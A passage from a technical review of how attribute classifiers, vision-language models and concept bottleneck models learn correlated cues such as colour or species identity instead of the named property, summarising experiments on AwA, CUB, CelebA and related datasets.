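| The same, with errors measured on the unseen categories | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

The trees that allowed for classifier errors beat DAP on all three datasets, and their advantage was larger when the classifiers were worse. With only 500 training images on AwA, the trees reached 28.0% and DAP reached 20.4%.

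The last row is an upper bound, not a usable method, because it needs labelled images of the unseen categories. On AwA it is 11 percentage points above the real method, a gap more than four times the real method's gain over DAP. Part of this gap comes from fitting the trees to the test images. The rest indicates that the classifiers make different errors on new categories than on familiar ones.

A classifier that learned "brown" instead of "furry" would produce this difference, and the trees would rely on it because it makes few errors on familiar animals. The method can reduce the influence of a classifier that does poorly on familiar categories, but it can't identify one that makes errors only on new categories. Jayaraman and Grauman tried measuring errors on the familiar categories whose attribute lists were most like those of the new ones, but this had a negligible effect.

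### Words that do not name one visual property

All these methods assume that "furry" or "open" has one correct meaning for each object. *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (Kovashka and Grauman, 2015) questions this even within one category. An "open" shoe may have an open toe, an open heel or both, and people who agree on the dictionary definition still disagree about particular shoes. Researchers usually take a majority vote and discard images with votes that are too divided, treating the disagreement as noise.

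Kovashka and Grauman chose twelve words whose meanings seemed likely to vary from person to person, such as "pointy", "ornate" and "formal" for shoes and "cluttered" and "rustic" for scenes. For each word, an average of 195 workers each labelled 50 images, using a written definition but no example pictures. One worker said a boot with a camouflage print was not ornate because the print was part of the boot, while another considered a rubber boot ornate because it had a flower print.

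The method describes each worker and each image by 50 numbers. It chooses them so that multiplying a worker's numbers by the matching numbers for an image, then adding the products, reproduces the label that the worker gave the image. In a simplified version with two numbers, "open toe" and "open heel", one worker might be (1, 0) and another (0, 1). A shoe with only an open toe is (1, 0), so the first worker's label is 1 and the second's is 0, and neither is a mistake.

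Kovashka and Grauman then sort workers with similar numbers into groups, between five and ten per word. They take a majority vote within each group and use the resulting labels to adjust a general classifier. They call each group's interpretation a "shade" of the word. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions on individual people's own labels for five of the twelve words.

| Word | One classifier for everyone | Adjusted to each person | Adjusted to each group |
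|---|---|---|---|
| Open (shoes) | 66.5% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Ornate | 56.4% | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| Pointy | 74.0% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Brown | 69.5% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Rustic | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

Group classifiers were the most accurate for all twelve words, beating the general classifier by an average of 3.4 points. Classifiers adjusted to each person were less accurate than the group classifiers, probably because one person supplies only about ten labels. In a simulated shoe search with two attributes, the group classifiers matched the person's own labels on both attributes 53.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the general classifier and 25% by chance.

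These results make it harder to say whether a classifier has learned the wrong property. An "open" classifier that responds to heels may be detecting a correlated cue by one person's definition of "open" and the property itself by another's. But the grouping does not remove correlated cues. If most of the shoes that a group labelled "formal" were black, that group's classifier can still learn "black", even if no one in the group thinks black makes a shoe formal.

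The problem is also smaller for some words than for others. Kovashka and Grauman chose words that leave room for interpretation, and they expect less variation in vocabularies made up mainly of concrete parts, such as those in field guides to animals. People are unlikely to interpret "has wheel" in several different ways.

### Deciding whether a correlated cue is acceptable

A correlated cue is useful if its link to the attribute will hold wherever the classifier is used and nobody needs the score to measure the attribute itself. Whether the link will hold depends partly on why it held in the training images. A link that comes from how the world works is more likely to hold than one that comes from which objects someone happened to photograph.

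Jayaraman and colleagues' method failed to label the blurred bird "feather". All birds have feathers, so a bird's outline should still indicate them in species absent from the training set. If the blur makes texture readings right only 60% of the time, while the outline identifies a bird correctly 95% of the time, someone sorting wildlife photographs into animals with and without feathers should use the outline. The outline will give the wrong answer for a wooden decoy, but few wildlife photographs show one.

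The same cue would be useless to a farmer checking photographs of hens for feather loss, because every bird has the outline of a hen whether or not its feathers are missing. If a photograph is too blurred to show the feathers, the classifier should report that it can't tell. A high "feather" score based on the outline would hide that uncertainty.

A search for pointy shoes fails both conditions if the classifier has learned "black". The link between pointy and black comes from the choice of training photographs and may not hold for next season's stock. Even if most pointy shoes in a shop are black, a shopper who searches for "pointy" would also get black shoes with round toes. A search for red pointy shoes would do even worse, because the classifier would lower the score of every matching shoe for not being black.

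The category is a better cue here, because the shop already knows which of its products are boots and which are sandals. It could use a separate "pointy" classifier for each, as Chen and colleagues do, without guessing the category from the image. It would still have to find out what the shopper means. Kovashka and Grauman found that "pointy" has different shades of meaning, including one about the front of the shoe and another about the heel. The shape of the heel is the named property if the shopper means the heel, but only a correlated cue if the shopper means the front.

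## Did learned deep features remove the problem?

Farhadi, Jayaraman and their colleagues mostly used hand-designed histograms of colour, texture and edges. Within a few years, many researchers had replaced these with features from deep neural networks, which learn what to measure from labelled images. Better features could in principle reduce the problem. In the earlier worked example, the classifier would have relied on texture instead of colour if the texture readings had been more accurate.

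Deep features raised scores. On the bird dataset CUB, Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) had a published AUC of 61.8 with hand-made features, and it reached 72.1 when Gan and colleagues ran it on deep ones. But better features add no information to the labels, so if every furry animal in the training set is brown, a classifier for "furry" may still learn "brown" instead.

Deep features could make the problem worse, because the network that produces them has usually been trained to recognize objects. It learns to give all cars similar features and to separate cars from buses. Attributes group images differently, because zebras, lions and mice are all furry, and a single car is both boxy and wheeled. Gan and colleagues therefore call attribute detection almost "orthogonal" to object recognition. An attribute classifier trained on such features can easily identify the kind of animal, which may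 be why a method that used only the seen categories performed about as well as DAP.

### Treating each category as a domain

A domain is a source of data with its own statistical pattern, such as scans from one hospital. Domain generalization means training on several domains so that the model also works on a new one. Gan and colleagues treat each category as a domain. A "four-legged" classifier trained on horses, cows, zebras and pigs should then work on a giant panda.

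Their method replaces the deep network's 4,096 numbers per image with a shorter list, of between 30 and 150 numbers in their experiments, and trains an ordinary linear classifier for each attribute on that list. To build it, they first compute a table $K$ of similarities between the $M$ training images, in which identical images score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. Each new number is a weighted sum of an image's similarities to all the training images, and the matrix $B$ holds the weights. They choose the $B$ that maximizes

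$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(\gamma\,B^TK^2B/M+(1-\gamma)\,B^TKLKB\right)}{\operatorname{tr}\left(B^TKQKB+B^TKB\right)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the results over all the new numbers.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $B^TK^2B/M$ | How much the new numbers vary over all the images |
| $B^TKLKB$ | How well similarity in the new numbers matches $L$, a table of how many attributes each pair of images shares |
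| $B^TKQKB$ | How far the category averages lie from the overall average ($Q$ depends only on the number of images per category) |
| $B^TKB$ | How complex the transformation is |

The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, balances overall variation against agreement with the attribute labels.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, so the labels play no part, and the training set has equal numbers of horses and cats. One candidate number is 1 for every horse and −1 for every cat. Another, which perhaps records whether the animal is lying down, is 1 for half of the horses and half of the cats and −1 for the rest. Both have a variance of 1 over the whole set. The variance of the category averages is 1 for the horse-or-cat number and 0 for the other. If the complexity term is 0.1 for both, the horse-or-cat number scores 1/1.1, or about 0.9, and the other scores 1/0.1, or 10. The method therefore favours the number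 that doesn't depend on the category.

Comparing averages can also capture other differences between categories. With the similarity measure that Gan and colleagues use, two categories whose averages match exactly before the projection shortens the list also match in every other statistical respect.

The aim conflicts with how Animals with Attributes (AwA) labels its images. Every bear is labeled "furry" and no dolphin is, so even a perfect fur detector would give bears and dolphins different averages. Shrinking the differences between categories can therefore remove part of the attribute as well. The label term counteracts this by rewarding features that are similar for animals with the same attributes. But two photographs of the same kind of animal share all 85 labels, so this term also rewards features that identify the animal. Gan and colleagues say the method should ideally match the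 distributions of images and attributes together, and leave this for later work.

### What the projection improved

The table compares DAP with two versions of the projection, all on the same deep features. The AUC figures (multiplied by 100) are for categories absent from training.

| Method | AUC, AwA | AUC, CUB | AUC, aYahoo | Zero-shot, AwA | Zero-shot, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 78.9 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 58.9% | 39.8% |
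| Projection without attribute labels | 83.9 | 76.0 | 82.3 | 63.6% | 42.4% |
| Full projection | 84.4 | 76.4 | 84.7 | 73.8% | 43.7% |

On AwA and CUB, nearly all the AUC gain comes from the version that builds its features without attribute labels. The new lists contain only information already in the 4,096 numbers, so the deep features held better evidence about attributes than standard training had extracted. The gain is smallest on CUB, which fits Chemmengath and colleagues' finding that correlations between attributes hardly change from seen to unseen birds.

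However, the projection also lets the classifiers combine the original features nonlinearly, which DAP's linear classifiers cannot do. Gan and colleagues do not report a version with the nonlinear step but without the term for category averages, so some of the gain may come from the nonlinear step instead of that term.

Adding the attribute labels raised the AUC on AwA by half a point but raised zero-shot accuracy by ten points. Gan and colleagues suggest that small improvements in detection produce larger ones in recognition. Alternatively, the label term may preserve the correlations among attributes, so an image's 85 scores fit one animal's list better even if each score is hardly more accurate.

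The full projection beat DAP on 71 of the 85 AwA attributes and 272 of the 312 bird attributes. Besides "swim", mentioned earlier, it could hardly improve "yellow", which DAP already detected almost perfectly.

### Networks trained on the attribute labels

Gan and colleagues left the network unchanged. Training the whole network on attribute labels could in principle produce features suited to attributes. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested such networks on AwA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on the attributes.

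They first looked for the attributes that depended most on another attribute. For a pair such as "spots" and "long leg", they divided the average "spots" probability on spotted animals with long legs by the average on spotted animals without long legs. They kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios among attributes that often occur together. In DeepFashion, for example, the dress shape "trapeze" depended on "striped".

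Their remedy, feature splitting, divides the network's last list of 2,048 numbers into two halves:

1. If a training image shows the attribute with its usual companion, or does not show the attribute, both halves contribute to the score and both learn from the image.
2. If it shows the attribute without the companion, training replaces the second half with its recent average and leaves that half's weights unchanged. Only the first half learns from the image.
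3. Training gives these rarer images more weight, so that the first half has enough to learn from.
4. On new images, the score uses both halves.

The first half should then come to represent spots, while the second can still represent whatever usually appears with them. Unlike feature selection or the 2014 grouping method, this keeps the context available.

Singh and colleagues tested each attribute with and without its companion. On DeepFashion, they measured how often the attribute was among the network's top three. Without the companion, feature splitting raised this rate from 4.9% to 9.2%, so the network still missed more than 90% of these cases. With the companion, the rate rose from 17.8% to 20.1%.

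Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* rebuilt all the methods from scratch because the original code was not public. They confirmed the gain on DeepFashion, where their score when the companion was absent rose from 7.0% to 12.2%. Their AwA results differed from the original ones. The table gives mean average precision for the 20 most dependent attributes on the ten unseen animals.

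| Method | Without companion, original | Without companion, reproduction | With companion, original | With companion, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 19.4 | 19.5 | 72.2 | 69.0 |
| Grouping method of 2014, on deep features | 18.4 | 20.6 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Feature splitting | 20.8 | 19.2 | 72.8 | 68.6 |

In the original study, feature splitting improved results and the 2014 method worsened them, while the reproduction found the reverse. Both effects are at most one to two points, so implementation details could account for them. Neither study shows that either method solves the problem on unseen animals.

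The gap of about 50 points between the two conditions overstates the dependence on context, because average precision also falls when positive images are rare. For one pair in the object dataset COCO-Stuff, Kim and colleagues report 984 test images with skis and a person, 9 with skis alone and 39,511 without skis. A random ranking, which uses no context, would score about 2.4% when the positives are the images with a person and 0.02% when they are the images with skis alone. Comparisons between methods on the same images do not have this problem.

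A likely reason for the weak results on AwA is that every photograph of a given kind of animal gets the same labels. The photographs labeled "spots" but not "long leg" therefore come from only a few kinds of animal. Giving these photographs more weight may teach the network to recognize those animals rather than spots.

Counting errors on the rarer images ten times worked better than feature splitting on DeepFashion. In the reproduction, it raised the share of attributes found without their companion from 7.0% to 29.5%, but its average over all 250 attributes was slightly lower than that of the other methods. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing dependence on context often lowers accuracy elsewhere, and that the best method depends on which errors a user can accept.

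### Correlated attributes in photographs of faces

Photographs of faces make it easier to study correlated attributes, because each image has its own labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each. In their example, people often wear hats and sunglasses outdoors and take both off indoors, so a "hat" classifier may rely on glasses and miss a hat on someone without them.

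Their remedy adds the missing combinations to the training set. They use a generative adversarial network, which turns a list $z$ of 512 random numbers into a realistic face. Since this network learned from the same portraits, simply adjusting the list to add glasses also tends to add a hat. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore find a direction $w_g$ in which glasses become more likely and a direction $w_t$ in which a hat does, both of length 1, and compute a second list:

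$$z'=z-2\,\frac{w_g^Tz+b_g}{1-(w_g^Tw_t)^2}\left(w_g-(w_g^Tw_t)\,w_t\right)$$

The score for glasses is $w_g^Tz+b_g$, where $b_g$ is a constant. If $w_g^Tw_t$ is 0.6, a step of length 1 towards glasses also raises the hat score by 0.6. The last bracket removes that part of the step. The new face has the same hat score as the original and the opposite glasses score, so adding both faces to the training set weakens the link between the two attributes.

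In their main results, the correlated attribute was gender, as CelebA's annotators perceived it. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier missed an attribute that was present. For 14 attributes with fairly reliable labels, such as "smiling" and "earrings", adding 160,000 pairs of generated faces reduced the average gap from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The 95% confidence intervals for the gap are about 5 points either way, so the evidence for this reduction is weak on its own. Two other measures of the difference between men and women also improved.

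Adding generated faces without their altered counterparts made the gap larger than it was with no generated faces. One would not expect more images with the same correlations to help if the labels don't determine which property the classifier learns.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found faults in the labels. Some men labelled "young" look older than women labelled "not young". The annotators' standard depended on gender here, so a classifier that matches the labels has to use gender too. Balancing the training images would not fix this problem, which differs from that of the "furry" classifier that learns "brown" from correct labels.

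The remedy helped more when the correlated attribute was easier to learn than the one the classifier was meant to detect. With gender as the correlated attribute, the gap fell by 3.2 points for attributes that were harder to learn than gender, but by only 0.8 for those that were easier. Gender was easier to learn than every other attribute in the comparison except glasses and hats. This may explain why so many face classifiers depend on gender.

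### Which of two correlated features a network learns

Researchers can rarely fully control which properties occur together in photographs, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained a network to classify the images, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier to predict shape, colour or texture from its internal activations. If this classifier is accurate, the network still represents the property in a form it can read.

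In one experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could use either. When the properties were shape and colour, colour could be read from the trained network almost perfectly, and shape much less accurately. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to read. In one of the two network designs tested, some layers carried less information about the less readable property after training than before, even though it predicted every label.

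The trained network favoured the property that was easier to read from an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. This suggests that a network trained on brown, furry animals would learn "brown" more readily than "furry", but Hermann and Lampinen did not test colour against texture in this experiment, and real fur has features that a printed texture lacks.

In another experiment, one property predicted the label perfectly and the second matched it only sometimes. The perfect predictor always became easier to read. The less reliable one usually stayed the same or became harder to read, and this pattern changed little until the two properties matched 90% of the time. Enough training images in which the properties disagree can therefore lead a network to favour the right one.

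This did not always happen when neither property was perfect. In a test without images, a small network received 32 binary inputs. Half of them contained a cue that a single weighted sum could detect, and the other half contained one that required combining inputs in a more complex way. The network relied more on the easier cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time.

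The classifier in the earlier worked example relied on colour because it could not measure texture accurately. Here, the network could have computed the harder cue without error, but training led it to the easier one. A network that can measure fur precisely may therefore still rely on "brown" if that takes less training to learn.

Hermann and Lampinen also suggest that training a network to name objects can suppress features that a later task needs. If shape is enough to name most animals, for example, the network may lose some information about their fur.

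Not all models prefer colour. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models, given a few ambiguous examples, generally extended the pattern by shape rather than colour, though to varying degrees.

### Attributes in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words, so one model can report any attribute without a separate classifier for each. It has also learned from vast amounts of text and images what objects usually look like. The correlated cue can therefore be the object's identity. For example, the model can recognize a rabbit and report two ears without counting them.

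*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of this. For each pair of images, the researchers generated a realistic image of a familiar subject and edited it to change the number of one part, such as giving a rabbit four ears. People checked all 554 pairs. The questions had four possible answers, and most of the counts were small, so that errors would not simply reflect difficulty with counting.

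| | Usual number of parts | Altered number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% correct | 97.5% correct |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% correct | 49.5% correct |

On the altered images, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual number for that subject and 11.4% were other wrong numbers, so about 77% of the errors matched what the object normally has. High accuracy on normal images did not prevent these errors. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but was right on only 47.5% of the altered ones.

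Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have inferred the usual number from recognizing the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which also suggests that recognition was part of the cause. Telling the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by the same amount, to 53.8%. Four models that could reason at length before answering gained an average of 3.8 points when they did.

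The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts for 64–67% of the images edited to remove a part, compared with 22–36% of those edited to add one. Farhadi and colleagues wanted attribute classifiers to report missing parts, which a model fails to do when it describes a three-legged dog as four-legged.

The altered images are artificial, and counting is harder than saying whether a part is present, so the 49.5% doesn't indicate how often these models misreport attributes in ordinary photographs.

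Models make a similar error with colour, where no counting is involved. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed five models black-and-white line drawings and asked what colour the object in the image was. Four of the models named a colour for 15–25% of the completely uncoloured drawings of objects such as apples. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did. No model made this error on plain shapes, which have no usual colour.

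Evidence from ordinary photographs seems at first to point the other way. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three small models 10,791 questions about attributes that the object in the photograph lacked, such as whether a denim jacket was leather. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" when shown the photograph and when shown a blank grey image instead. The leaning with the photograph correlated with wrong answers at 0.76 to 0.84, and the leaning with the blank image at only 0.07 to 0.18. They conclude that visual information, rather than expectations learned from language, explains most of these errors.

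The high correlation is nearly automatic, because a model answers "yes" whenever it leans towards "yes" with the photograph present. The low correlation is more informative, since it indicates that the words in the question rarely cause the error by themselves. But a blank image contains no jacket to recognize, so if a model sees a jacket in a photograph and infers leather because many jackets are leather, the error is counted as visual. The result agrees with the finding by Alzahrani and colleagues that naming the subject matters little, but it does not show how often recognizing an object leads a model to the wrong attribute in ordinary photographs.

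## Do concept bottleneck models predict concepts from the wrong evidence?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores a fixed list of named concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the category from those scores alone. The part that scores the concepts, the concept predictor, is in effect a set of attribute classifiers, so it too can learn correlated context. When it does, a concept score depends on wrong evidence, meaning image content that a person would not accept as showing the concept.

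Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and counted Lampert and colleagues' attribute method among its earlier versions. Their main example is a radiologist who grades arthritis from knee X-rays with a model's help. She can check whether the model gave "bone spur" a high score. If it mistook a flaw in the image for a spur, she can lower the score and the model will recompute the grade. This correction works as intended only if the "bone spur" score measures bone spurs.

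### Training and correcting the model

Write $g$ for the concept predictor and $f$ for the label predictor, which turns concept scores into a category. The output for image $x$ is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. They compare three ways to train it:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the true concept values, each without reference to the other.
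- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\right]$$

Here $L_Y$ is the error on the category $y_i$, $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. Joint training also uses the category error to adjust the concept predictor. With a small $\lambda$, a concept score can come to represent something other than the named concept if that helps predict the category.

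On the bird dataset CUB, Koh and colleagues found the following error rates.

| Training | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | – |

They also simulated a person correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On knee X-rays, which have ten concepts and severity grades from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical (root mean square) error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on birds, although accuracy didn't rise much until several had been made.

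Koh and colleagues say that such corrections are valid only if the predicted concepts match the true ones, and they check this by measuring concept accuracy on new images. They add in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the images are skewed. CUB's concept labels make it easy for such a model to score well.

### How 312 attributes became 112

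The original CUB labels come from single crowd workers who were not bird experts. One might call a belly red, while another might call the same belly rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

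Koh and colleagues replaced CUB's instance-level concept labels with class-level ones, which brought all the difficulties of class-level labels. They acknowledge that some birds don't match their class's labels, because parts are hidden or because males differ from females and young birds from adults. Most later work on CUB uses the same 112 concepts.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get 100% of the concepts right by identifying the species and looking up its list of 112 values, the same shortcut that the animal table in AwA allows.

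Suppose a concept bottleneck model identifies a bird's species and then looks up that species' values for the 112 concepts. If it names the species correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks a similar bird that differs on 17 concepts, its concept accuracy is $1-0.2\times17/112$, or 97.0%. Koh and colleagues' joint model got 80.1% of species and 96.9% of concepts right, so lookup alone could produce figures like these, though they don't show that the model works this way.

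Koh and colleagues tested one source of wrong evidence, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, such as a forest path for one species of cuckoo. In the test images, they shuffled the scenes among the species. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of these images, and the joint concept model in 48.2%. They explain that several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds during training and is less tied to any one of them.

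The joint model's concept error was 6.9% in this test, about twice the rate on ordinary photographs. Some of the increase may come from the pasted images being harder, so it is uncertain how much comes from the background. The test also can't show whether the model uses one part of the bird to predict concepts about another, such as the head for the wing, because only the background changes.

### Tests of where the evidence lies

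In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for the evidence behind concept predictions with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The first of their three methods computes how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, the second averages this response over noisy copies of the image, and the third (Integrated Gradients) adds it up along a series of images that runs from noise to the photograph.

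Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to draw saliency maps for training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the methods marked the leg. They found the same problem in jointly and independently trained models, so the category error that reaches the concept predictor in joint training cannot be the only cause.

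However, these are example pictures, with no count of how often the saliency maps highlight the wrong region. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models. A map can highlight the wrong pixels even when the model uses the right ones.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) point out in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that when labels don't include locations, it is unclear what a concept score is based on. They also found that a model is at greater risk of failing to tell concepts apart when those concepts are highly correlated.

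*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that if a concept correlates with enough others, a predictor can use only those others and still make few errors. For example, suppose five concepts each match "red wing" on 80% of images, with independent mismatches. A majority vote of the five then matches "red wing" on 94% of images, whether or not the wing is in view.

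Accuracy can rise when a model predicts concepts from the wrong evidence. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) tested this on coloured handwritten digits, varying how often a digit's colour matched its number. It used concept embedding models, a later design that gives each concept an embedding (a list of numbers) as well as a score. As the match became more frequent, accuracy rose on concepts, on the final task and after corrections, because the models could predict the number from the colour. This gain would disappear on images in which colour and number are unrelated.

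Two groups measured more systematically where the evidence lies, and Saralajew and colleagues summarize both results. Huang and colleagues checked whether the peak of the model's activation map for each concept fell near the right body part, using the points that mark body parts in CUB. In standard models, most concepts failed this test with each of the eight networks used to extract image features.

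Raman and colleagues want each concept prediction to depend only on the region that shows the concept, a property they call "locality". In one test, they masked parts of birds and measured the change in concept accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points for a concept embedding model and a probabilistic variant, whether the masked region was relevant or irrelevant. If the models needed to detect a beak to score "hooked beak", masking beaks should have lowered accuracy much more.

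Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five models on CUB independently and swapped their parts, so that one model's label predictor used another's concept scores. Species accuracy fell by only 0.49 points, and the five concept predictors agreed on 95.7% of concepts, so the scores have a stable meaning across models. But all five models learned from the same class-level labels, so they could share the same wrong evidence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that even a predictor trained only on concept labels may detect a blue background if wings always appear against one.

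### The October 2026 audit: labels and species information

Saralajew and colleagues' October 2026 study of CUB is the most thorough test of this question so far. They compared the class-level labels with the original per-image labels for the same 112 concepts and found that the two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to only 84% among the labels that workers were sure of, which make up about 55% of the total.

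They conclude that a predictor that reports what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that accuracy far above this requires predicting typical concepts that the image does not show. The 82% limit is probably too low, because a single worker labelled each image and some of the disagreement must be worker error. Hidden parts explain only a minority of the disagreement. When a part is hidden, the class-level label is "present" and the worker's label is "absent", but 64–65% of the disagreements are the reverse. These could come from differences between males and females, or from workers using different names for the same colour, such as "red" and "rufous".

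The predicted concepts give more direct evidence of lookup. Saralajew and colleagues rounded a concept embedding model's scores to yes or no and found that the predictions for an image differed from the nearest species list on an average of 3.9 of the 112 concepts. The workers' labels for an image differ from the list for the bird's own species on about 20. Worker error inflates the second figure, but a model that followed individual photographs would probably not stay so close to a standard list.

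They then measured how much information the concept scores contain about the species. To do this, they fitted probes to the concept scores and, for the concept embedding model, to its embeddings. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the species from a trained model's outputs while the model stays fixed.

| Model | Labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on embeddings |
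|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

The concept embedding model predicts species better than the probe on its scores, so some species information reaches its prediction through the embeddings without appearing in the scores. This is a form of leakage, which is a separate problem from predicting concepts from the wrong evidence. The ordinary concept bottleneck model has a smaller gap. Saralajew and colleagues say this gap may partly arise because the model's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not.

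A probe identifies the species with about 69% accuracy from the scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to identify the species from the workers' per-image labels, and the best reached 37.5%. The scores thus hold much more information about the species than the labels that describe what workers saw.

Some of this extra information may be legitimate. A label records only whether a beak is curved, while a network may also measure how curved it is. Noise in the labels also makes species harder to predict from them. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough reference range rather than an upper limit.

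### Limiting each score to a small patch

If much of the species information comes from outside the named part, it should shrink when each score can draw on only a small area. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks in which the features at each location depend only on a small square patch around it. For concept $i$, the model turns the features at location $(u,v)$ into a list of numbers $z_i(u,v)$ and compares it with a list $p_i$ that it has learned for the concept:

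$$s_i(x)=\max_{u,v}\,\cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The score is the best match anywhere in the image, so one can trace it to the patch that produced it. The models in the table learned only from class-level concept labels. The images were 224 × 224 pixels.

| Patch behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
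|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting the scores to patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, reduced species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5, so most of the lost information was not needed to predict the concepts. Results for smaller patches are harder to interpret because those patches cannot show a beak's shape or a wing's pattern. Species and concept accuracy fall together at those sizes, and part of the lost species information may reflect worse concept detection.

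Saralajew and colleagues also found that, with 33 × 33 patches, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, because the concept scores were also being trained to predict the species. Making all concepts share one set of features, instead of giving each its own, reduced both accuracies.

The experiments do not cover every combination of settings, and a BagNet differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size. The paper presents the results as evidence of where species information enters the scores, not as a measure of how much each design choice contributes. The most constrained model reaches 43% with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels. The paper describes both as within the reference range around 37.5%, but it gives no limits for that range, so the agreement is loose.

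### Does the score come from the right part of the bird?

Even a small patch can be in the wrong place, so Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the centre of the best-matching patch lay within 34 pixels of the marked body part for the model with 33 × 33 patches. They counted only images in which the part was visible, the concept was labelled as present with fair certainty, and the model had predicted it.

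| Concepts about the | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model usually predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is highly distinctive of the species, and the species determines every concept label. The 80% for head concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model detects them properly, since a model that used the head for every concept would also score well on them.

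Per-image labels made the model much less dependent on the head. The two models differed only in their labels, so this is good evidence that class-level labels cause much of the problem. The result also agrees with Margeloiu and colleagues' finding that models use the wrong evidence even without joint training.

The model did badly on tails and legs with both kinds of label. A circle with a 34-pixel radius covers about 7% of the image, so guessing a random location would work roughly as well for these parts. They are small and may lie near the edge of the picture, where the model has fewer patches.

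In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as the same colour on the wing and on the belly. They checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels. Chance is 50%, so even the better model barely distinguished the two parts.

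### What happens when the part is blurred

A standard concept model's scores cannot be traced to an image patch. Saralajew and colleagues tested such models by blurring the body part that a concept describes and measuring the change in the concept's score. They compared this change with the change from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. All the models in this test had learned from class-level labels.

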